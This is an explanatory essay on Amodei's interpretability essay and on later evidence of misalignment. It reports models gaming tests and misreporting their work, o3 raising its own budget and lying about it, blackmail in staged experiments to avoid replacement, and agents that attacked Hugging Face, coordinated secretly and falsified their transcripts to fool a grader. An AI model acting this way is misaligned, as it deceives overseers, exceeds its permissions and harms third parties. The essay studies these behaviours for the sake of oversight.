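# "The Urgency of Interpretability": Anthropic's April 2025 call to understand AI models before they become too powerful

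## What does the essay say, and what must a reader know to follow it?

*The Urgency of Interpretability* is an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He published it on his personal website on 24 April 2025, and Gülen (2025) reported on it the next day in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model, as opposed to its outward behavior. Amodei argues that people can learn to see inside AI models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful, but that they will have to hurry.

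Amodei had worked on AI for about a decade when he wrote the essay. He had been a senior research scientist at Google Brain and then vice president of research at OpenAI, where he helped develop the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to Mike Froman's introduction of him at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees. They wanted a company that put safety more clearly first, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, meaning its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its shares began trading publicly in November 2026.

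Interpretability was central to Anthropic from its founding. Chris Olah, one of the founders, had already worked on it at Google and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described it as "a big, risky bet" that might one day allow something like a code review of a model.

### Why developers cannot read their own models

A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, but nobody writes a language model's functions directly. Developers choose a general architecture, a broad body of text and a training algorithm. Training then adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the model predicts and answers well. Olah likes to say that such systems are "grown more than they are built", and Amodei extends the comparison to a gardener, who picks the species, water, sunlight and trellis but cannot foresee the plant's exact shape.

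Developers can see every calculation a model performs. A neural network consists of many small units called neurons. Each one multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The numbers the neurons produce as the model processes a text are called its activations. Given enough time, a person could do these calculations by hand. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* says that the company understands the mathematics exactly, but not why it produces the model's behaviour.

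Suppose a model summarises a company's accounts and leaves out a large debt. An engineer can print every multiplication that led to the summary, but the printout doesn't explain the omission because none of its entries is labelled "debt" or "leave this out". It is also very long, since a model performs billions of computations for every word it writes, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Neuroscientists have much the same problem with recordings of single brain cells.

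*The Black Box Myth*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that people in the industry exaggerate how much of a "black box" AI models are. It says that models respond to text by generating similar text, and that this already explains why a model placed in a story about unethical conduct may continue the story unethically. But it grants that Amodei is right about the narrower subject of his essay, the inner workings of the connected neurons.

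### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that tries to explain a model's behaviour through its internal parts and how they interact. Its early successes came from image models. Researchers found single neurons that responded to cars and others that responded to wheels, and showed that wheels at the bottom of the picture helped activate the car neuron. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept a person can recognise, such as "wheel".

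Language models seemed much messier. Olah, Amodei and their colleagues found some neurons with a clear meaning, but most responded to many unrelated words and ideas. They attributed this to superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a toy version with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together stand for a cat, 1 and 3 for a chair, and 2 and 3 for bread. Studied alone, neuron 1 seems to have no clear meaning, since it fires for both cats and chairs.

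Three neurons gain nothing from this code, but the gain grows quickly with size. A set of n neurons contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 neurons offer almost 50 million. The price is interference. If a text mentions both a cat and a chair, all three neurons fire and the pattern for bread appears as well. The code therefore works only when few concepts are present at once. (Real models use graded mixtures of many neurons and not on-off pairs, but the trade is the same.)

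To undo the mixing, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. It turns a list of activations x into a much longer list f, and then tries to rebuild x from f. In the usual form, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt copy, ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries in f, and λ sets how heavily that sum counts. The first term rewards an accurate copy and the second rewards a list that is nearly all zeros. With so few entries active at a time, each one tends to settle on a single recognisable thing. Amodei mentions an entry for hedging or hesitating and another for genres of music that express discontent. Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and had another AI system write the descriptions. Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts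 or more, in which case 30 million would be about 3 percent of them at best.

Amodei wrote about superposition with some confidence, but the idea has since become less settled. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the output of a sparse autoencoder does. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata and Olah had found the image-model circuit that first introduced the idea of superposition, and Cammarata now argues that the field misread that circuit. Cammarata roughly estimates that 90 percent of neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately.

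In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested on 23 open models the related claim that a model needs only a few of its neurons at any moment. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each piece of text, but a larger number. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Anthropic's own researchers have work on both sides of the dispute over whether finding features requires a second network. They were still developing sparse autoencoders, which are such networks, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. None of these findings does away with features.

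A circuit is a group of connected features that together carry out a step of the model's processing. Amodei's example is how a model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the answer through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The word "Dallas" activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with a feature for naming a capital to produce "Austin". To rule out the possibility that the model had memorised the whole sentence and skipped the "Texas" step, the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* also describes this experiment.

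In this kind of intervention, called steering, a researcher strengthens or weakens a feature and watches how the model's behaviour changes. Lindsey and colleagues also replaced the antonym feature with the synonym feature, and the model completed "the opposite of small is" with "little". The best-known case is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude in which Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

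A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to tell whether a given property is present. To build one for harmful requests, they collect the activations from a few thousand harmful and harmless texts, label each one, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. They can then run it on new texts. Probes take little compute, but somebody has to decide beforehand what to look for and supply the labels. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried to avoid this work by picking out suitable neurons already in the model. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

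### The dangers, and the trouble with testing for them

Amodei wants these tools for practical purposes, and the two dangers that matter most below are misalignment and misuse. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims or shows tendencies its developers did not intend. A mild example would be a coding model that deceives its users about whether its program works, and a grave one would be a model that seeks power. Misuse means people using a model to do harm, for example to make a biological weapon, and the model may be doing exactly what they ask.

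Developers routinely look for misalignment by talking to a model and watching what it does. But a deceptive model would also deceive its examiners, and Amodei compares the method to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Many recent models also write out reasoning before they answer, which developers can read. It might contain a remark such as "the tests fail, so I will change the tests". Reading it helps only to the extent that the model writes down what drives its answer. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

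Tests are also less reliable if a model has evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises, whether or not it says so, that it is probably being tested. For example, if an examiner plants a password in a simulated office to see whether a model will steal it, the model may leave it alone only because it recognises the test. Anthropic anticipated this problem in 2023, writing that a future model that passed even very hard tests could be safe or could be "playing along", and that telling these cases apart seemed nearly impossible without interpretability.

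One way to test whether an interpretability tool can help find a flaw in a model is an auditing game, in which some researchers plant a flaw and others look for it. Anthropic ran one shortly before the essay was published. A "red team" gave a model a hidden flaw, of the kind where a model exploits a loophole in its task, and several "blue teams" tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools.

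### The argument

With these terms in hand, the reasoning of the essay comes down to four steps.

1. **Opacity underlies many of the risks of AI.** Developers cannot see the mechanisms that would produce misaligned behaviour, so they can neither predict it well nor rule it out. For the same reason they struggle to show sceptics that the danger is real. Misuse has a similar root. The only way to discover a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards, is to try it, whereas a view of the inside might let developers block all such tricks systematically. Amodei adds some costs of a more ordinary kind: a lender that must by law explain its mortgage decisions cannot leave them to a system that nobody can explain.

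2. **Recent advances make a "brain scan" for models plausible.** Amodei has in mind a check-up that would very probably reveal a wide range of problems, from a tendency to lie to gaps in the safeguards. Developers would scan a model, treat what they found by further training, and scan again, much as a doctor uses MRI. He attaches a condition to this. Developers should be very hesitant to train a model directly on the results of the scan, because it might then learn to look healthy. Interpretability should serve like a test set, the data that researchers hold back from training so that they can check a model honestly.

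3. **Capability is moving faster.** Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, which from April 2025 means between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that powerful AI, in his phrase a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

4. **So people must hurry interpretability along.** Amodei believes that nobody can stop the technology but that people can influence the order in which its parts arrive. He does not treat the race as all or nothing, since each advance lets developers diagnose somewhat more than before.

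Amodei ends with three requests. He asks companies, universities and independent researchers to put more work into interpretability, and suggests that neuroscientists consider switching fields. He asks governments to make AI companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, though he thinks it is too early for a law that prescribes the tests. He also asks for export controls on chips to China, so that democratic countries gain a lead of a year or two and can use part of it to make interpretability work. He gives his own company, Anthropic, until 2027 to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

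## Where did the essay place misalignment among the dangers of AI?

Amodei lists misalignment first among the harms that come from not being able to see inside AI models, and he writes more about it than about any other. He also says that nobody has solid evidence of its most dangerous forms. Quoting only one of these points makes him sound either alarmed or unconcerned.

### The list of harms

The list appears in the section "The Dangers of Ignorance" and includes only harms that Amodei traces to the opacity of AI models. He leaves out mass unemployment and autocrats armed with AI, both of which he had written about before, presumably because seeing inside a model would do little about either. The first danger on this list may therefore not rank first among all the dangers of AI.

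| Harm, in Amodei's order | Words in the main text (approximate) | How he puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, including deception and power-seeking | 270 | "one major concern", which AI training makes "possible" |
| Misuse, such as help with biological or cyber weapons | 125 | "very difficult" to prevent reliably |
| Uses that caution or the law rules out | 90 | models are "simply not used" there |
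| Scientific predictions that give no insight | 60 | a present fact, which interpretability can help with |
| Not knowing whether AI systems are sentient | 55 | he "suspects" it will be important |

Misalignment takes up nearly half of the passage. Amodei spends part of that half explaining why evidence for it is missing, which suggests that he expected some readers to doubt the danger.

Amodei does not list the dangers in order of how sure he is of them. He is surest that AI is going unused in some areas, such as mortgage decisions and settings where a few mistakes would do great harm. He is nearly as sure that biologists often learn little from AI's improving predictions of DNA and protein sequences, because they cannot follow the patterns behind them. He is confident that people can trick a model past its safeguards, but he does not estimate how likely anyone is to build a weapon with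 its help. He is most tentative about deception and power-seeking, writing that training "makes it possible" that models will develop them and that they "might" have an incentive to emerge.

The essay seems to list the dangers by seriousness, at least until the last one, AI sentience. Amodei calls it one of the "more exotic" consequences of opacity and gives it two sentences, plus a footnote about three times as long. In the footnote, he writes that nobody could trust a model's own reports about its wellbeing, because developers might accidentally train it to pretend to be fine. He makes much the same argument about deception.

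### A grave danger with thin evidence

Amodei ranks misalignment high in several passages. He refers to "the severity of these alignment risks", and when he lists what the "brain scan" he hopes for should find, he puts tendencies to lie, deceive and seek power ahead of weaknesses in a model's safeguards. His strongest sentence is about the AI systems he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". They would be central to the economy and national security, and would act with so much autonomy that he finds it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". Autonomy matters because a model that works alone for days has more chances to pursue an aim that nobody gave it. But Amodei is condemning ignorance there, not predicting that the systems will turn against people, and by writing "totally" he leaves open how much understanding would be enough.

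Other passages present the danger as unproven. Amodei writes that models behave in ways their developers did not expect, but that none of this behaviour has yet reached "major levels of concern". He says the case that training might produce deceitful or power-seeking models rests on "vague theoretical arguments", which some people find thoroughly compelling and others find laughable. He sympathises with both groups. In his eleventh footnote, he disputes "the claims of advocates" and says he does not think truly compelling evidence of the dangers of autonomous AI exists.

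Amodei never mentions extinction in the essay or uses the words "catastrophe" or "existential". The nearest he comes is a remark at the end that powerful AI will shape "humanity's destiny". This reflects a choice about tone more than his beliefs, since in 2023 he signed a public statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. But a newcomer could finish the essay without learning that anyone in the field worries about human extinction.

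These passages are easier to reconcile if we separate how bad a danger would be, how likely it is and how good the evidence for it is. Amodei treats misalignment as something that could be terrible but for which the evidence is poor. He takes almost no position on how likely it is. He gives no probability, and he writes that opacity itself makes it "hard to know for sure how dangerous" these risks are.

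That last point affects how much comfort anyone should take from the missing evidence. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency. Suppose also that her tests never raise a false alarm and would expose a real tendency nine times out of ten. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4 percent.

If the tests would expose the tendency only one time in ten, the chance falls much less:

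(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18 percent.

The figures are invented, but they show why Amodei can say that the evidence is missing without saying that the danger is small. He thinks developers' tests for deception are weak, so a clean result should barely reassure them. The arithmetic also doesn't much help people who think the danger is large, because it gives no reason to start at 20 percent instead of 1 percent. The examiner has to base that choice on the theoretical arguments, which is probably why Amodei can sympathise with people who find those arguments unconvincing.

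### Where the missing evidence might come from

Amodei doubts that AI companies could slow down to deal with a risk, even if all of them were in democracies, because AI is worth so much money. He compares the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe. But he thinks truly compelling evidence of danger would make a slowdown "just barely possible", and that interpretability is the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence. In 2023 Anthropic had already called it "essential" to develop compelling evidence if future large models turned out to be very dangerous, and had given this as one reason to work with large models.

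Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had argued nearly the opposite earlier in April, in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*. If a method for reading a model's internals indicated that some action would have terrible consequences, and people could not see why even after an explanation, he doubts that the finding would persuade anyone to take strong and expensive measures, even if the method had excellent support. He expects the same of a deception probe that gives suspicious readings whenever researchers offer the model a fake chance to escape. He thinks that persuading people requires evidence that comes down to something the model did that many of them can understand.

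Greenblatt agrees that looking inside a model could help researchers find a prompt on which it does something plainly terrible, and then show people the result. If an AI sabotaged a piece of safety research, its internals might also help show whether it had meant to. Amodei could accept both points, so the disagreement is narrower than it first looks. It concerns a model that has not yet misbehaved in any way people can recognise. Amodei wants to catch such a model "thinking power-hungry, deceitful thoughts", whereas Greenblatt expects that evidence of this kind would convince mainly specialists. He thinks it could still be useful to them, because staff who believed it could guard against the model more carefully, and it could trigger commitments that a company had made in advance.

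Greenblatt's argument is stronger as a political forecast. A government will find it easier to justify a costly pause by pointing to an act of sabotage than to a pattern of activations. But his argument does not weaken the internal evidence. Amodei is most concerned with the case where a deceptive model behaves well until it has real power, and in that case the evidence that would persuade the public may arrive too late to be useful.

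### Was there already evidence of deception?

Within days of publication, a critic disputed Amodei's claim that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception and power-seeking in "truly real-world scenarios". The critic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, both recent models, were already notorious for reward hacking (scoring well on a task without really doing it) and for lying to users in ways that suggested they knew better. The critic also counted Microsoft's Bing chatbot, "Sydney", as an obvious earlier case of power-seeking.

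The companies' own reports support much of this. In February 2025 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the model repeatedly failed to write a program that passed its tests, it sometimes wrote one that just returned the expected answers, or it changed the tests. Nobody had deliberately trained it to do this; the behaviour came from reward hacking during training. User testing missed it because it was rare in normal use, but automated classifiers found it in the training transcripts, and the company partly corrected it before release. The model was cheating, but hardly deceiving anyone, since it often added a comment to its code that pointed out the special case.

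The same system card has better examples of deceit. Anthropic ran classifiers on the model's written reasoning for 9,833 prompts, and they flagged 0.37 percent, or about 36 cases, as deceptive. Many of these were harmless, such as role-play that called for some dishonesty. In another case, a user asked for a scientific paper about sugar, with references. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would invent credible references, then listed more than twenty sources without telling the user that many of them did not exist.

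OpenAI (2025) summarised outside testers' findings on o3 in a system card published eight days before Amodei's essay. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, detected reward hacking in about 1 percent of attempts at its tasks. One task was to make a piece of code run faster. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by altering the timer so that the code appeared to take almost no time.

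Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave o3 a budget of 100 computing credits for a job that needed more and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500. When an administrator asked about the unusual usage, it said it had stayed within the original budget and made up another explanation for its success. In a different test, it promised not to use a certain tool so that it would be given administrator rights, then used the tool anyway. Apollo had set up these situations and strongly nudged the model towards its goal, so the tests only approximate real use. Both organisations judged that o3 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

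Amodei had partly anticipated the objection in his third footnote. He accepts that models lie in experiments where researchers guide their training in a "somewhat artificial way". He also accepts that models do something like "cheating on the test" in the real world, though he calls this more degenerate than dangerous. But he has not seen dangerous behaviour emerge more naturally, or a general intent to deceive people "for the purposes of gaining power over the world".

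This is a good answer on power-seeking. o3 took resources it had no right to when it raised its own budget, but it took them for its assigned job. Neither system card describes a model trying to gain lasting power for itself. Sydney's remarks are not conclusive either, because a chatbot can talk about wanting power without having any stable aim.

The footnote is a much weaker defence of Amodei's claim about deception. A model that plans to invent its sources and then presents them as real has deceived its user, whether or not it seeks power. Anthropic's staff caught a model doing this by reading what it wrote, without using interpretability. In 2023 Anthropic itself had listed dishonesty and "a stated desire for power" among the ways AI behaviour had already departed from what developers intended. Amodei could say that he meant deception in the service of power, and the footnote supports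 that reading. But most people who read only the main text would take it to mean that nobody had seen real deception of any kind, which was no longer true by April 2025.

The footnote also depends heavily on the word "dangerous". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of gaming its tests emerged about as naturally as anything can in a commercial model, so Amodei can exclude it only because it did little harm. People who worry about misalignment care about such cases mainly because of what they imply about later models. If training rewards a model for appearing to succeed, a more capable model may learn to appear to succeed in ways that are harder to notice and have worse consequences. Amodei's remark about present harm doesn't address this risk.

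Amodei could fairly point out that written reasoning gives developers only a partial view. Anthropic tested this by slipping clues to the right answer into multiple-choice questions. When a clue changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's reasoning mentioned using it, on average, 30 percent of the time on one set of questions and 19 percent on another. The reasoning never mentioned using the clue when it was a piece of grading code, which the model could exploit only by cheating. So developers can catch some deception by reading the reasoning, but they should expect to miss a lot of it. This supports Amodei's case for better tools, even though it weakens his claim about the evidence.

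### Did the rivalry with autocracies matter more to him?

The same critic thought the essay much better than Amodei's previous one, partly because he now acknowledged misalignment directly. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei described the good that powerful AI might do and deliberately set most of the risks aside. He mentioned misalignment only in a parenthesis, remarking that with an unaligned AI "we're back to talking about risks". He said far more about autocracy, calling AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate" and proposing that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve military superiority while sharing its benefits with countries that support them. The hopeful purpose of *Machines of Loving Grace* explains why it barely mentions misalignment, but not why it offers a strategy against autocracy and only a passing remark on misalignment.

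Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to American ones at a lower cost. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that this made limits on chip sales to China "even more existentially important". He warned that China could match the United States in AI, put more of its talent and money into military uses, and take a commanding lead in everything. He did not mention misalignment. Many safety researchers think losing control becomes most likely when AI systems help make even smarter ones, but Amodei discussed that possibility there only as a way for America and its allies to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

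Read after these two, *The Urgency of Interpretability* can look like a modest addition to a view Amodei already held. He begins by recalling his earlier argument that democracies should build powerful AI before autocracies do, and introduces interpretability as "an additional opportunity". He also writes more firmly about staying ahead of China than about safety. Democracies "must remain ahead", but they "may be able to" use part of their lead to make interpretability work, so on this plan the time available for safety depends on the size of the lead.

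That describes the plan correctly, but it does not prove that Amodei thought losing to China would be worse than losing control of AI. His stated reason is that if the two countries reached powerful AI at the same time, the pressure between them would make any slowdown "essentially impossible". Someone who considered misalignment the worst danger could recommend the same plan if he also believed that nobody slows down in a close race.

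Asking Amodei about a case where the two aims conflict, such as an agreement that would slow both countries and end the United States' lead, could distinguish these views. He does not discuss any such case. That omission is the best evidence that the rivalry took priority, but it is not strong evidence, because he may have thought an agreement hopeless.

### What the essay can show about Anthropic

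Amodei published the essay on his own website, but he announced a company goal in it and thanked "many people within Anthropic" for comments on drafts. The essay is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic's chief executive was willing to argue in public after colleagues had had a chance to object, though it offers little evidence of how the company weighed these dangers in private or divided its money and staff among them. Amodei also wanted sceptical researchers and governments to support interpretability, which gave him a reason to concede that the evidence is thin.

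Anthropic's other documents suggest that its emphasis changed with the audience. Its 2023 statement on safety listed two sources of risk, first the difficulty of aligning very capable systems and then the disruption from rapid progress. After the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Anthropic asked that the next summit focus on the need for democracies to keep the lead, the risks of AI and economic change, in that order. A month later, responding to a White House request for advice, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it supported efforts to strengthen "America's dominance and leadership" in AI. *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy* summarizes the recommendations, which included government testing of models, tighter export controls and 50 gigawatts of new power. The White House had asked how to promote American AI, so an answer in those terms was likely and shows little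 about what worried the company most.

The 2023 statement is more informative because Anthropic explains in it why it would not settle on one ranking. If alignment turns out to be easy, the company wrote, the main risks will be deliberate misuse and the effects of automation and shifting power between countries. If it turns out to be impossible, nobody should build very advanced AI, and Anthropic's job will be to warn people of the danger. The company did not know which case was true, or whether the truth was somewhere in between. It added that the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful systems existed, so it should act as though the worst case were still possible. Amodei's essay fits this view fairly well, though he says much less about the worst case.

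In May 2025, a month after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The *System Card* (2025) for these models included, for the first time, a detailed alignment assessment that covered many kinds of misalignment. It also included an assessment of the models' welfare, so Anthropic formally examined both the first and last entries on Amodei's list. Because these assessments took staff and time, they are better evidence of the company's priorities than the order of the list, though they don't show how likely it thought either danger was.

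Not everyone at Anthropic wrote about the danger as Amodei did. In a later post, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still "very worried" about future ones. He agreed with Amodei about current models but was much more willing to say that he expected trouble. Amodei's own emphasis also changed. By January 2026 he had written a long essay about AI's dangers, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he was deeply worried that governments, companies and the public were vastly underestimating what could go wrong.

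## Has the evidence of dangerous misalignment that the essay found missing since appeared?

Some of this evidence has appeared. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. That goes well beyond the "cheating on the test" that Amodei called more degenerate than dangerous. But he also predicted that "smoking gun" evidence would most likely come from interpretability, and so far it hasn't. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents after a security alert, and investigators worked out what the agents had done by reading their written output.

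### The blackmail experiments

In June 2025, two months after the essay, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which describes experiments in which language models blackmailed a fictional executive. Researchers gave a model the role of "Alex", which read a company's email and could send messages without approval. From the emails it learned that an executive called Kyle was about to replace it with another system and was having an affair. In the main version, the researchers had also told the model to serve American interests, while the company was moving towards a more global strategy. Nobody asked the model to threaten anyone. In a second scenario, someone claiming to represent a rival company asked the model for confidential defence blueprints.

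The researchers tested 16 models from several companies, running each one 100 times per condition. The table shows how often each of eight of these models misbehaved, as a percentage of its runs.

| Model | Blackmail, with replacement and a goal conflict | Blackmail, with replacement only | Leaking blueprints, with a goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
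| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44 |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone and only one run ended in a leak, so these pressures caused the behaviour. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent, which is still too high for the instruction to count as a safeguard.

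These rates, including the 96 percent figure, are weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use, because the researchers repeatedly reworked the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave. They also closed off milder options, for example by implying that Kyle's colleagues had already failed to change his mind and that the rest of the board could not be reached. Anthropic admits that mentioning the affair so close to the shutdown may have nudged models into using it.

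The models' suspicions that they were being tested also affected the results. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test, it decided in 65 percent of runs that it was, and it blackmailed Kyle in 6.5 percent of those. In the 21 percent of runs where it decided that the situation was real, it blackmailed him 55 percent of the time. It did not decide in the other 14 percent. Even if it had blackmailed him in all of those, the overall rate would have been about 30 percent, far below the 86 percent or more without that instruction.

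Anthropic suggests that more realistic scenarios might therefore produce more misbehaviour. That may be right, but a model already reasoning towards blackmail may also be more likely to say the situation is real. The company concedes that it is very difficult to tell what a model believes without sophisticated interpretability.

The blackmail results are better evidence than the experiments with artificially guided training that Amodei had set aside, because the models had their usual training and only the situation was artificial. But Amodei asks for evidence from "truly real-world scenarios", and Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use. An artificial scenario can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but not that a situation anyone is likely to meet would lead to it, because the researchers designed the scenario to produce blackmail.

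A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team later explained the purpose of the work to the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus, in a remark that Willison (2026) reposted. The team wanted results it could describe to policymakers, "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about misalignment. This motive suggests that the team, like Greenblatt, already expected a story about behaviour to persuade people. It doesn't make the results false, and Anthropic published its code so that others could repeat the work.

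### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

An AI agent is a running copy of a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a command line. On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, the agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve a "flag", a hidden string that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access.

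Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a service OpenAI provided for installing software. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks discussed in these messages.

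OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, now Redwood Research's chief scientist. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

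Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that a grader would check their transcripts to see whether they had obtained the flags honestly. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how this grader worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

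The damage was out of proportion to the agents' purpose. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own research network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a cluster of computers there.

Many of them recognised that this was wrong. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this manipulative. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues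 searched the transcripts for agents that had thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

### How people found out

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents on an ExploitGym test that were using the software service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic knocked the service out. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

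Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later, after an alert about unusual use of login credentials. OpenAI accepts in its report that some early signals could have led it to act sooner, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also noted.

Interpretability did not contribute to the discovery, and it seems not to have contributed to the explanation either. Wijk and colleagues relied mainly on the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They could not ask the main model questions, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI reviewed written reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of runs. Neither group lists the models' activations among its evidence.

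OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, since the company had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident.

The written record has weaknesses that bear on Amodei's argument. It was far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

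Some agents had also learned to falsify the record of their own actions, and at least 96 transcripts contained small tests of this. The agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated grader, and the investigators found only weak evidence that they also aimed to deceive people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This seems inconsistent with the altered transcripts, unless the investigators received a different record from the one OpenAI uses for monitoring.

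### Misaligned models or faulty tests?

There are good reasons to blame the test. OpenAI gave the agents impossible tasks, large budgets and a flawed sandbox, and switched off safeguards that its customers' models have. When it later ran ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The tasks also asked for hacking, so an agent that hacked the wrong target strayed less from its assignment than an accounting assistant would have by doing the same.

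But the test mainly explains why the agents had the opportunity and the temptation to attack. It doesn't explain why so many of them carried on after writing that the attack was outside their task. Their instructions had told them to use only the specified flaw. Some agents faced with the same board chose not to go ahead, so the situation didn't make the attack unavoidable.

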